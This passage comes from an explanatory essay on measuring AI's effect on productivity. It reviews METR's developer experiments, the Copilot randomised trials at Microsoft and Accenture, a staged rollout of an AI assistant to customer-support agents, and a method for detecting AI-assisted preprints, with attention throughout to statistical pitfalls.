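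AI often didn't save developers time, because they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and had already spent time prompting and checking the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand. All the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

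Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the tools' unreliability, and unwritten knowledge that the tools lacked. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older data, which the model could not have known. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks, and one developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.

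With only 16 participants, none of these explanations is well established. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to show that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for this group to roughly zero.

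Developers in the experiment mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and many later models are far better at programming, so the result is dated. It also came from experts working on large, old projects with strict reviewers, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to most software work.

### The second experiment

METR recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The design was the same, except that METR paid them $50 an hour. By then, many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can read a project, edit files and run tests for a long time without further instructions.

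| | Start of data | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | February 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | August 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | August 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second experiment include zero. Even so, if the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the comparison is between different groups, and the ones who returned were those still willing to do half of their tasks without AI.

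The intervals cover only chance variation among the developers and tasks in the study. METR was worried about the people and tasks that were missing, which the intervals don't account for.

### Why the data are unreliable

After the first experiment, one developer said they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to lose AI on half of their work. By the second, a growing share of developers felt the same way. If these developers gain more from AI than others do, an experiment without them will understate the average saving. The first experiment gives mixed evidence on whether they do. Developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down, but results were better on the tasks where they expected more from it.

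Those who did join held back some of their work. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand. An invented developer with ten tasks shows how strongly this can distort the result:

| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
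|---|---|---|---|
| 6 submitted | 360 | 330 | 8% |
| 4 withheld | 480 | 160 | 67% |
| All 10 | 840 | 490 | 42% |

The experiment would report 8%, however many such developers it recruited. A larger sample only makes the wrong number more precise.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to both problems, because developers received less compensation for giving up a tool. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it changed the pay at the same time, so the data can't separate the two. Lower pay could also have discouraged busy or highly paid developers for reasons unrelated to AI, and it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the estimate.

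Some developers accepted no-AI tasks but didn't finish them, and one finished none. In the first experiment, developers had left about as many tasks unfinished with AI (six) as without it (seven). If developers abandon no-AI tasks that take longer than forecast, the remaining no-AI times are too short and AI looks less useful than it is. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't correct this, because they don't include the extra time.

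Most of these problems make the measured saving too small, and METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. Others could make the saving too large. Some developers said that agents had led them to attempt different kinds of task that suited AI, so a large time saving may come from work of little value. Others said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI, which could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which version was better.

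### Timing several agents at once

A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, which makes it hard to say how long either task took. Suppose three tasks would each take 40 minutes by hand. A developer has agents working on all three between 9:00 and 10:00, and divides the hour equally between them:

| Timing rule | Minutes per task | Total | Compared with 120 minutes by hand |
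|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish of each task | 60 | 180 | 50% longer |
| Only the developer's own attention | 20 | 60 | 50% shorter |

Both rows describe the same hour. Developers in the second experiment told METR they had difficulty reporting their time when they worked like this. Logging the whole running time made AI look too slow, while forgetting some of the checking or the time lost to switching made it look too fast.

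METR (2026) tried another way of measuring in a study of its own staff. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees in January 2026 and divided each day into ten-minute windows. A window counted as working time if the person typed at least one message in it, and counted once even if they were running several agents. Messages at 9:02, 9:08 and 9:31 therefore counted as 20 minutes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI.

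Dividing the second time by the first gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The employee with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR thinks the experiments may understate what people can gain by working in parallel, because they randomised tasks one at a time.

METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound, so the factor of 13 doesn't mean that somebody got 13 times as much done. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually higher. The windows are crude, because half an hour of silent reading counts as nothing and a one-word message counts as ten minutes. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without the agent. Someone who works at four times the speed for four hours and then spends four in meetings is 2.5 times as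 productive over the day.

### Which tasks to count

Even if everyone in a trial followed the rules, researchers would have to decide which tasks to compare. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, with each document and each code change taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer makes eight changes a day instead of four.

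With AI, the old day's work (four documents and four changes) would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work (four documents and eight changes) takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides time sensibly, the gain in the value of the work is between these two figures. If AI made code changes five times as fast instead of twice as fast, the two figures would be 67% and 200%.

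METR's estimates are harder to treat as lower bounds because the tasks that developers withheld may include some they would never do by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. The developers listed tasks knowing that AI existed and that they might not get it, so their lists probably fell somewhere between what they would have done before AI and what they would do with it. In the transcript study, Cadillac tasks made up about 47% of the estimated no-AI time in a sample from one employee. If two of the invented developer's four withheld tasks were Cadillac tasks, the 42% figure would overstate the gain.

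The ordering also assumes that people know where AI speeds them up, and in the first experiment they misjudged it.

### Six other designs

In its February update METR listed six ways to continue, and each gives something up.

| Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | They cost more, and a few intense days may not resemble normal work |
| Records of how people use AI | People choose when to use it, so selection effects return |
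| Questionnaires, with studies of how people spend their time | Developers misjudged their own speed in 2025 |
| Fixed tasks that researchers choose | The tasks are less realistic and may suit AI unusually well |
| Tests of agents working alone | They leave out the person who has to prompt and check |
| Giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none | More people would refuse, and the estimate is less precise |

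Paying developers can solve part of the refusal problem, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with an agent costs $3,000 in the group without AI and $300 in the group with it.

Fixed tasks stop developers from withholding work, but they may not resemble real software work, a problem METR designed its first experiment to avoid. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that writing such a server is unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

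Randomising developers instead of tasks also removes the choice of which tasks to submit, but it requires half of the participants to give up AI for everything. Because this design compares different people, researchers would need many more developers, and fewer are now willing to take part.

### What METR has published since

As of December 5, 2026, the early-2025 paper is still the only developer experiment that METR features on its home page. METR's later work on productivity mostly uses other kinds of evidence.

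Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated in retrospect that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, midway through the period when METR was measuring a slowdown among the developers it studied. Both figures can be right, since the two groups were different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains. In a May review of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because its own research had shown how badly calibrated such answers can be.

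Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead based an estimate on the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under a standard economic model, if researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high.

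That calculation treats a line of AI-assisted code as equal to a line written by hand. In the first METR experiment, among developers who had tasks with and without AI, the finished code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Taking 1.83 as the central figure reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable estimate, though some colleagues disagree. Kwa also reports that developers preferred AI too strongly for a randomised trial to be possible.

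For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Lorica reports that the team found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

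This measures how fast a company's models improve, which is closer to what METR ultimately cares about than the time to fix a bug. But there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare it with. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

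### Time, commits and lines of code

METR fixed the list of tasks before measuring time, and the projects' reviewers kept quality roughly constant. Many researchers use measures that are easier to collect. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. Nine measured completion time, four counted commits (saved sets of code changes) and one counted lines of code. The pooled estimate includes no measure of quality.

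Counts of commits or lines of code can rise without developers getting more done. So can counts of pull requests, which the trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture used. Time spent on a task is also hard to interpret if the task grows when AI is available, or if the result is worse.

The average effect was 0.33 SD, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58, but it depended heavily on where the study took place:

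| Setting | Studies | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 SD |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 SD |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 SD |

Only the laboratory figure differs significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks are shorter and more structured, and don't require people to find their way around existing code. They tested six features of the studies as possible reasons for the variation, and only the setting was significant. They did not test the choice of outcome, so some of the gap between settings could come from comparing minutes in one setting with commits in another.

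They also found that the average stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. A running average is a poor way to detect the effect of better models, because the older studies dilute each new one. Six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot, and the search ended in 2025, before wide use of the agents that made METR's second experiment so hard to run.

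## Randomised access to AI inside companies

METR paid its developers to do some of their work without AI, and many still refused. Large companies could set up a control group more easily in 2023, when Microsoft limited each of them to 300 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most employees would go without the tool anyway, so a company lost little by assigning some of the licences at random.

In a randomised trial inside a company, people do their ordinary work for months and decide for themselves when to use the tool, so the results come closer to what a company would get by buying it. These results are also harder to interpret than those from a laboratory, because many people hardly use the tool, output varies from week to week for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody grades the work.

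In the trial that Dillon and colleagues report, Microsoft's marketing team recruited the 66 companies. Each agreed to allot at least 50 licences at random and to find at least twice as many participants as licences. The companies chose the participants, who were mostly analysts, project managers and similar staff in early or mid-career. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same trial, reports that most companies kept their highest-priority workers out because each participant had only a 50% chance of a licence.

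Both groups could also use ChatGPT and other chatbots, so the trial measures what Copilot added to whatever AI people were already using. That may be less than the effect of having AI rather than none.

### Three hours for users, 1.4 hours for access

An April 2025 version of the study covers 6,000 workers over six months. In it, Dillon and colleagues report that people who used Copilot spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, or 25% less, while access to it saved an average of 1.4 hours. Dividing the effect of access by the effect on users gives the difference in usage between the groups:

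1.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 47%

A licence therefore turned a little under half of the workers into users. Because the 3 is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 56%.

Since nearly everyone with a licence tried Copilot at least once, the 47% must be based on a stricter definition of use. Later versions define a user differently. The shares in the first two rows below and the 1.6 hours in the last row come from the same division.

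| Version | Who counts as a user | Hours saved by users | Hours saved by access | Share who are users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | People who used the tool | 3 | 1.4 | 47% |
| May 2025 | People who used it in at least half of the weeks | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| November 2025 (second half of the trial) | People who used the tool | 2 | 1.6 | 80% |

The saving per user ranges from 2 to 3.6 hours, while the saving from access stays between 1.3 and 1.6 hours. Two vendors with equally good tools could advertise very different savings just by defining "user" differently.

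Usage also depended heavily on the employer, so the average over the 66 companies is a poor guide to what any one of them would get. At the company with the lowest usage, licence holders used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, and at the company with the highest, in 75%. The employer explained 26% of the variation in use between workers, compared with 12% for their earlier habits in email, meetings and documents and less than 5% for their industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management made the difference, but they could not observe either.

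### What the software counts as email time

All of these figures come from activity logs, which are Microsoft's automatic records of what people do in Outlook, Word and Teams, without the content. In the May version, the clock starts when a worker opens an email and stops when they close it and open no other for 15 minutes. Take someone who opens an email for one minute at 9:00, 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30:

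| | Time with an email open | Logged email time |
|---|---|---|
| All four emails | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Without the 9:10 email | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |

Skipping a one-minute email removes 19 minutes from the log, because the gap between 9:01 and 9:20 is now too long to count.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* counts only the time people had an email open. By that measure, the control group spent 2.8 hours a week on email, compared with an average of 11.7 hours before the trial in the May version. Access to Copilot saved 12 minutes a week, compared with 77 in the May version, and regular users saved 31 minutes. The earlier paper covers 56 companies, so the samples differ slightly, but most of the sixfold gap between 12 and 77 minutes must come from the difference in measurement.

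The 77-minute figure is probably too high because it includes whatever people did between messages, such as working in a spreadsheet, and the 12-minute figure is probably too low because it leaves out writing replies. Neither is likely to count time spent asking Copilot's separate chat window what is in an inbox.

Regular users also gained about 4 hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. An hour in a meeting or at lunch counts if the worker doesn't open Outlook. Access cut email during the working day by about 1 hour a week but added 1.4 hours of concentration time, because less email can join short stretches into longer ones that count. For example, a worker who skips the one email between two 20-minute stretches, neither of which would count alone, gets a 40-minute stretch that does.

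### Habits that one person can change

The May version gives these results for the rest of the working week. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

| | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hours in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
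| Hours in Word per week | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Hours from start to finish, documents with one author | 158 | +1 | +1 |
| Hours from start to finish, shared documents | 288 | −42* | −73* |

People used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, but they spent no less time in meetings. The interval for the effect of access on meeting time runs from about −0.01 to +0.17 hours a week, which rules out a saving of even one minute a week.

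Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that AI makes meetings more useful, so people may hold more of them, which could cancel out any time saved. The other is that meetings are harder to change because they require coordination. Workers can change how they handle their inboxes without asking anyone, but a shorter meeting needs the agreement of everyone in it. Dillon and colleagues favour the coordination explanation because the mix of meetings hardly changed. The clearest change in meetings was also one that people could make alone, as workers with a licence were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early.

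A simpler possibility is that Copilot could not have shortened meetings even if everyone had agreed to try, because a summary saves a lot of time for someone who skips the meeting but very little for someone who attends.

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should change more for workers whose colleagues also have it. Dillon and colleagues split the sample by the share of a worker's closest colleagues who had a licence, at the median of 11.9%, and found no significant differences between the halves. This is weak evidence either way, because even in the upper half only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, and the experiment did not randomise how many colleagues got one.

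Regular Copilot users finished shared documents three days sooner, a 25% cut, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly changed what people can do by themselves. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers used Copilot to keep up with their coworkers' edits, and that longer projects left more time to save. The result is also based on few documents, since regular Word users completed a shared one only about every seven weeks.

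These times run from the first edit until 90% of the edits are done, including nights and weekends. They show how long colleagues waited for a document but not how long anyone worked on it.

### 26% more pull requests

The logs that Cui and colleagues used count finished pieces of code. Their trials tested the GitHub Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which was still an autocomplete tool and not an agent. The version in *Management Science* covers 4,867 developers at three companies and reports that those who used the tool completed 26.08% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is

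26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 6% to 46%

That range excludes zero but is wide. For a developer who completes one pull request a week, it means between 3 and 24 extra pull requests a year.

The large number of developers makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Cui and colleagues combine the three trials by weighting each one by 1 ÷ (standard error)², which gives the noisier trials less influence:

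| Company | Developers | Effect on users | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight in the pooled estimate, because its control group lasted only six weeks. The 26% estimate therefore mostly reflects the result at Microsoft, where the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

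Pull requests are also a very uneven measure. Accenture's developers completed about one every eight weeks, and at Microsoft nearly two-thirds of the weekly counts were zero. One weekly count there was 892, presumably from a script.

Several choices affect the 26% estimate, most of all the decision by Cui and colleagues to give more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. The weighting is reasonable, because a week in which both groups use the tool equally provides no evidence of its effect. Without the weighting, the estimate is 19%, with an interval from −11% to 48%. Their registry entry dates from October 2024, after the trials had ended, so readers can't check whether the weighting was in the original plan.

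Accenture also ran an earlier trial, in April 2023, but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, developers with Copilot completed 39% fewer pull requests, but this estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with a large gain. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%, with an interval of 2% to 41%.

The effect of access is much smaller than 26%. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups got Copilot, being offered it raised pull requests by 4.7%, with an interval of −2% to 12%. The gap is mostly due to low take-up. Most of the Microsoft developers who signed up did so near the end of the period, so usage in the two groups differed by only about 18 percentage points on average.

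The paper's abstract highlights larger gains among less experienced developers. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among Copilot users with shorter service and 13% among those with longer service, but a gap that large would often arise by chance. The difference in the effect of being offered Copilot is statistically clearer (+15% against −5%), though newer staff were also more likely to take up the offer. The 13% figure is also lowered by counting anyone who ever used Copilot as a user, because long-serving developers stopped using it more often.

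### What the logs leave out

A log can record that someone submitted code or answered an email, but not whether the code was good or the answer correct. Cui and colleagues looked for indirect signs of quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from 60% to roughly 66%, which is reassuring. At Accenture, the number of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) nearly doubled, while the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked. That isn't necessarily wasteful, but it makes the number of builds a poor measure of productivity.

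The logs also don't record whether anyone needed the work. An unread report counts as a completed document, and a feature that no customer uses counts as a pull request if a reviewer approves the code.

It is also unclear where the saved email time went. Access cut email by 1.3 hours a week, while meetings rose by about 5 minutes and Word by about 7, and neither increase was statistically significant. That leaves roughly an hour a week unexplained. About 18 minutes of the saving came from email outside the usual working day, so some people probably had more free time in the evenings. The rest may have gone into other software, careful thought or longer breaks, which are worth very different amounts to an employer.

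### When colleagues are in different groups

In both studies, people with the tool worked alongside people without it, and spillovers between them can raise or lower the measured effect. In a hypothetical team of ten, each person finishes 10 tasks a week until five of them get an AI tool and start finishing 12.

| Effect on the five without AI | Their tasks per week | Gain that a trial would report | Gain per person across the team |
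|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| They have more of their colleagues' work to review | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| They pick up solutions from their colleagues | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |

The trial reports the largest gain for the team that benefits least, because the extra reviewing makes the control group look worse.

In either study, one worker's use of AI could have affected colleagues. Longer AI-drafted emails would take colleagues more time to read, and a forwarded meeting summary would save them some. The typical worker in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had only one close colleague with a licence, so these effects were probably small. They may matter more in software teams, where somebody has to review every pull request. Microsoft limited spillover between the groups by randomising about two-thirds of its developers in whole teams.

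Neither study randomised how many licences each team got. Doing so would let researchers measure spillovers by comparing people without the tool in teams with many licences to people without it in teams with few.

The control group can also become impatient for access. At Microsoft, developers without GitHub Copilot heard about AI coding tools and began asking for them, and the company ended the trial early, in April 2023. Usage had only recently begun to differ enough between the groups to be informative.

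### The companies' part in the trials

Microsoft sells both Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. In the main paper on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four of them worked at Microsoft at the time. Microsoft checked the paper for privacy, but the researchers had full discretion over the results. Two of the six researchers on the GitHub Copilot paper were also Microsoft employees, and MIT's Generative AI Initiative funded two of the others.

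This doesn't seem to have produced one-sided reporting. The first paper reports that meetings and document counts didn't change, and the second includes the abandoned Accenture trial with its negative estimate. The companies' influence is clearer in how the trials were set up. The employers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had volunteered to be early adopters and chose which staff took part. The companies in the GitHub Copilot trials decided how long the control group would wait and how hard to promote the tool. Microsoft sent its developers an email describing GitHub Copilot as a way to raise productivity, while Accenture provided training and asked managers to encourage use.

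Commercial decisions also limited the data. Microsoft did not keep complete usage data for Accenture's first trial after Accenture abandoned it, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that nobody in the control group used Copilot until October 2023. This trial had the least favourable result of the four, and the assumption makes it the hardest to interpret.

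## Staged roll-outs and before-and-after comparisons

Microsoft and Accenture could compare randomly chosen groups because the trial was planned before the tool arrived. More often, a company rolls out an AI tool as budgets and training slots allow, or workers start using one on their own. Researchers can still learn something afterward by using known or guessed start dates to compare people who already have the tool with people who don't have it yet.

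Economists call it a staged or staggered roll-out when access reaches people at different times, and usually analyse it with difference-in-differences.

### What can go wrong when access comes in stages

Difference-in-differences removes fixed gaps between early and late adopters, but not gaps that would have widened or closed without the tool. Managers often decide who goes first, and the tool looks better than it is if they pick the people who are improving fastest or a team that is about to recover from an unusually bad quarter. Workers who choose for themselves may sign up because a big project is starting, and the extra output then comes partly from the project.

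A less obvious problem arises when the effect of the tool grows over time. Suppose AI adds 2 reports a month in an office's first month with it and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes:

| Reports finished | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, AI from month 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Office B, AI from month 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 1 and 2, office A gains 2 and office B gains nothing, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of 2. Between months 2 and 3, office B gets AI and gains 2, but office A also gains 2 because its effect is still growing. If office A serves as the control group for that step, the estimated effect is zero. The standard regression for this kind of data mixes both comparisons and gives 1, although the average effect over the three office-months with AI is 2.7. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who don't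 have the tool yet.

### Customer problems solved per hour

*Generative AI at work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, analyses a staged roll-out at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. It covers 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, and about 3 million customer chats between September 2019 and June 2021. During that time 1,636 agents got an assistant built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies and linked to help pages during the chat, and the agent could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

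The timing of access was partly arbitrary, which helps the comparison. Two employees of the AI supplier ran all the training sessions alongside their other work, and the contract limited the number of users. Managers chose who went to which session and tried to spread each team across sessions to limit disruption for customers. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

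The main outcome is resolutions per hour:

resolutions per hour = chats handled per hour × share of chats resolved

Before getting AI, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or about 1.97 resolved chats an hour. (The paper's appendix describes the calculation as a division, but only multiplication gives this figure.) The average chat lasted 43 minutes, so agents handled about 103 minutes of chat per hour of work, which means they averaged about 1.7 chats at once. Timing single chats would therefore miss part of a tool's effect.

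Support work is much easier to measure than writing. The software records when each chat starts and ends, customers go to whichever agent is free, and one agent does the whole job. The company's algorithm also provides a rough test of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It classifies a chat as resolved or not based on the text and whether the customer came back later, so an agent who rushes customers finishes chats faster but resolves fewer of them. For writing, Noy and Zhang had to pay three people to grade each press release, and any two graders agreed only modestly.

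Some subcontractors didn't collect resolution data consistently, so the main result uses only 56% of the monthly records. The customer satisfaction data cover only customers who answered the survey.

### How firm the 15% is

The regression behind the main result can be written as

resolutions per hour = agent's baseline + calendar month + months of experience + β × AI + error

where AI is 1 once the agent has access. β is 0.30 resolutions an hour, or 15% of 1.97. Without the agents' baselines and experience it is 0.47, or 24%. The agents who got AI were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it, and newer agents improve quickly with or without AI. About a third of the simple estimate came from differences like these.

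Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled 15% more of them per hour. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved hardly changed on average, so the agents didn't get faster by doing worse work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the effect in several other ways:

| Method | Extra resolutions per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.30 | 15% |
| Four newer methods for staged roll-outs | 0.22 to 0.58 | 11% to 29% |
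| Using the date when the agent's team first got access | 0.55 | 28% |
| The 22 agents from a small pilot | 0.20 | 10% |

"Generative AI at Work" describes its alternative estimates as similar to the main result. All are positive, but the largest is more than twice the smallest, and the 95% intervals of some don't overlap. Three of the four newer methods give a larger effect than the main regression. We would expect this if the gain grew with time, though the month-by-month estimates show it mostly levelling off after the second month. I read the study as evidence for a gain of somewhere between 10% and 30%, with the main estimate of 15% towards the cautious end.

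The team-date method avoids bias from managers giving stronger agents access first, because it uses only the date when the first person on the team got access. The results would still be misleading if managers started with teams that were about to improve anyway. The researchers could not make full use of the pilot's randomization. The company randomly picked about half of some 50 agents in August 2020, but the researchers never learned who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got AI with everyone else who didn't have it.

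### Novices and top agents

The gains varied widely with skill and experience. Agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more chats per hour, while those in the top fifth gained almost nothing. Agents in their first month on the job gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, and those with more than a year's experience had no detectable gain.

Quality also fell among the best agents, with small but statistically significant drops in the share of chats resolved and in customer satisfaction. The supplier had trained the assistant on the company's old chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so it offered novices something like a good colleague's answers but offered top agents a version of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that its suggestions distracted top agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one. These agents followed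 more of the suggestions over time, even though their quality had fallen. That could eventually make the assistant worse too, because it learns from their chats.

Some of the gap in gains between weak and strong agents may be regression to the mean, as in the BCG experiment. The researchers plotted average output for weaker, middling and stronger agents, and it rose in all three groups after they got AI. Regression to the mean therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have widened the gap.

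### Learning during outages

Agents who had AI from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This could be because they had learned more or because they had a better tool.

System failures let the researchers test whether agents had learned from the assistant or only relied on it. The assistant occasionally stopped making suggestions for minutes or hours, for instance when an engineer crashed it with a load test. Chats during these outages were shorter than before the agents got AI, with the clearest gains six to nine weeks after they started using it. This suggests that agents had learned, since chats should have returned to their old length if agents had only been relying on the assistant. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month improved, while those who had ignored most of them generally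 didn't.

The faster chats during outages suggest that agents learned from the assistant, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the estimated savings during outages in weeks 6 to 9 were about 5 to 9 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes when the assistant was working. Learning alone can't easily explain why agents would be faster without the tool than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Second, among the agents who followed the most suggestions, chats had already shortened by about three minutes over the ten weeks before they got access, so some of the later improvement may be the same trend continuing. Third, the company recorded resolutions only by month, so nobody knows whether the quick chats during outages solved the customers' problems.

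### Who stayed in the job

Support centres lose staff quickly, and replacing one agent in the United States costs a firm an estimated $10,000 to $20,000, so keeping staff could be worth as much to an employer as faster chats. Among agents with less than six months' experience, those with AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month, from a baseline of 25%. Among agents with more than a year's experience, the difference was about 3 points and could be due to chance.

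One possible reason is that the job became more pleasant. The tone of customers' messages improved by about half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter.

The retention result is weaker than the productivity result. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare each person with their own past. If managers gave access to people they expected to stay, the tool would appear to improve retention even if it had no effect. Consistent with that worry, the top fifth of agents gained no productivity from AI but still left less often. The baseline attrition rate is also oddly high. If a quarter of new agents left every month, about 97% would leave within a year, compared with 60% in the industry estimate the paper quotes. The measure may include seasonal workers who stopped taking chats, or people whose records ended for some other reason.

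### Guessing when scientists started using AI

The support company knew the day each agent got access. Scientists don't announce when they start using a chatbot, so Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, inferred the start date from the writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

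To build their detector, they took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appears in the two sets. An abstract from after ChatGPT's release counts as AI-assisted if its words are similar enough to those in the rewritten set. A researcher counts as an adopter from the month of their first such abstract, and the study compares adopters' output with that of similar researchers whose abstracts were never flagged.

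| Rise in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker. If AI mostly makes writing in English easier, the people who find it hardest should gain most, and the results in the table are consistent with this.

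### Busy months look like adoption

The detector can only flag someone in a month when they post a paper. If each abstract independently has a probability *p* of being flagged, the probability of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 10%, that is 10% for a month with one paper and 27% for a month with three. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the months in which people appear to adopt AI are therefore disproportionately months in which they post many papers.

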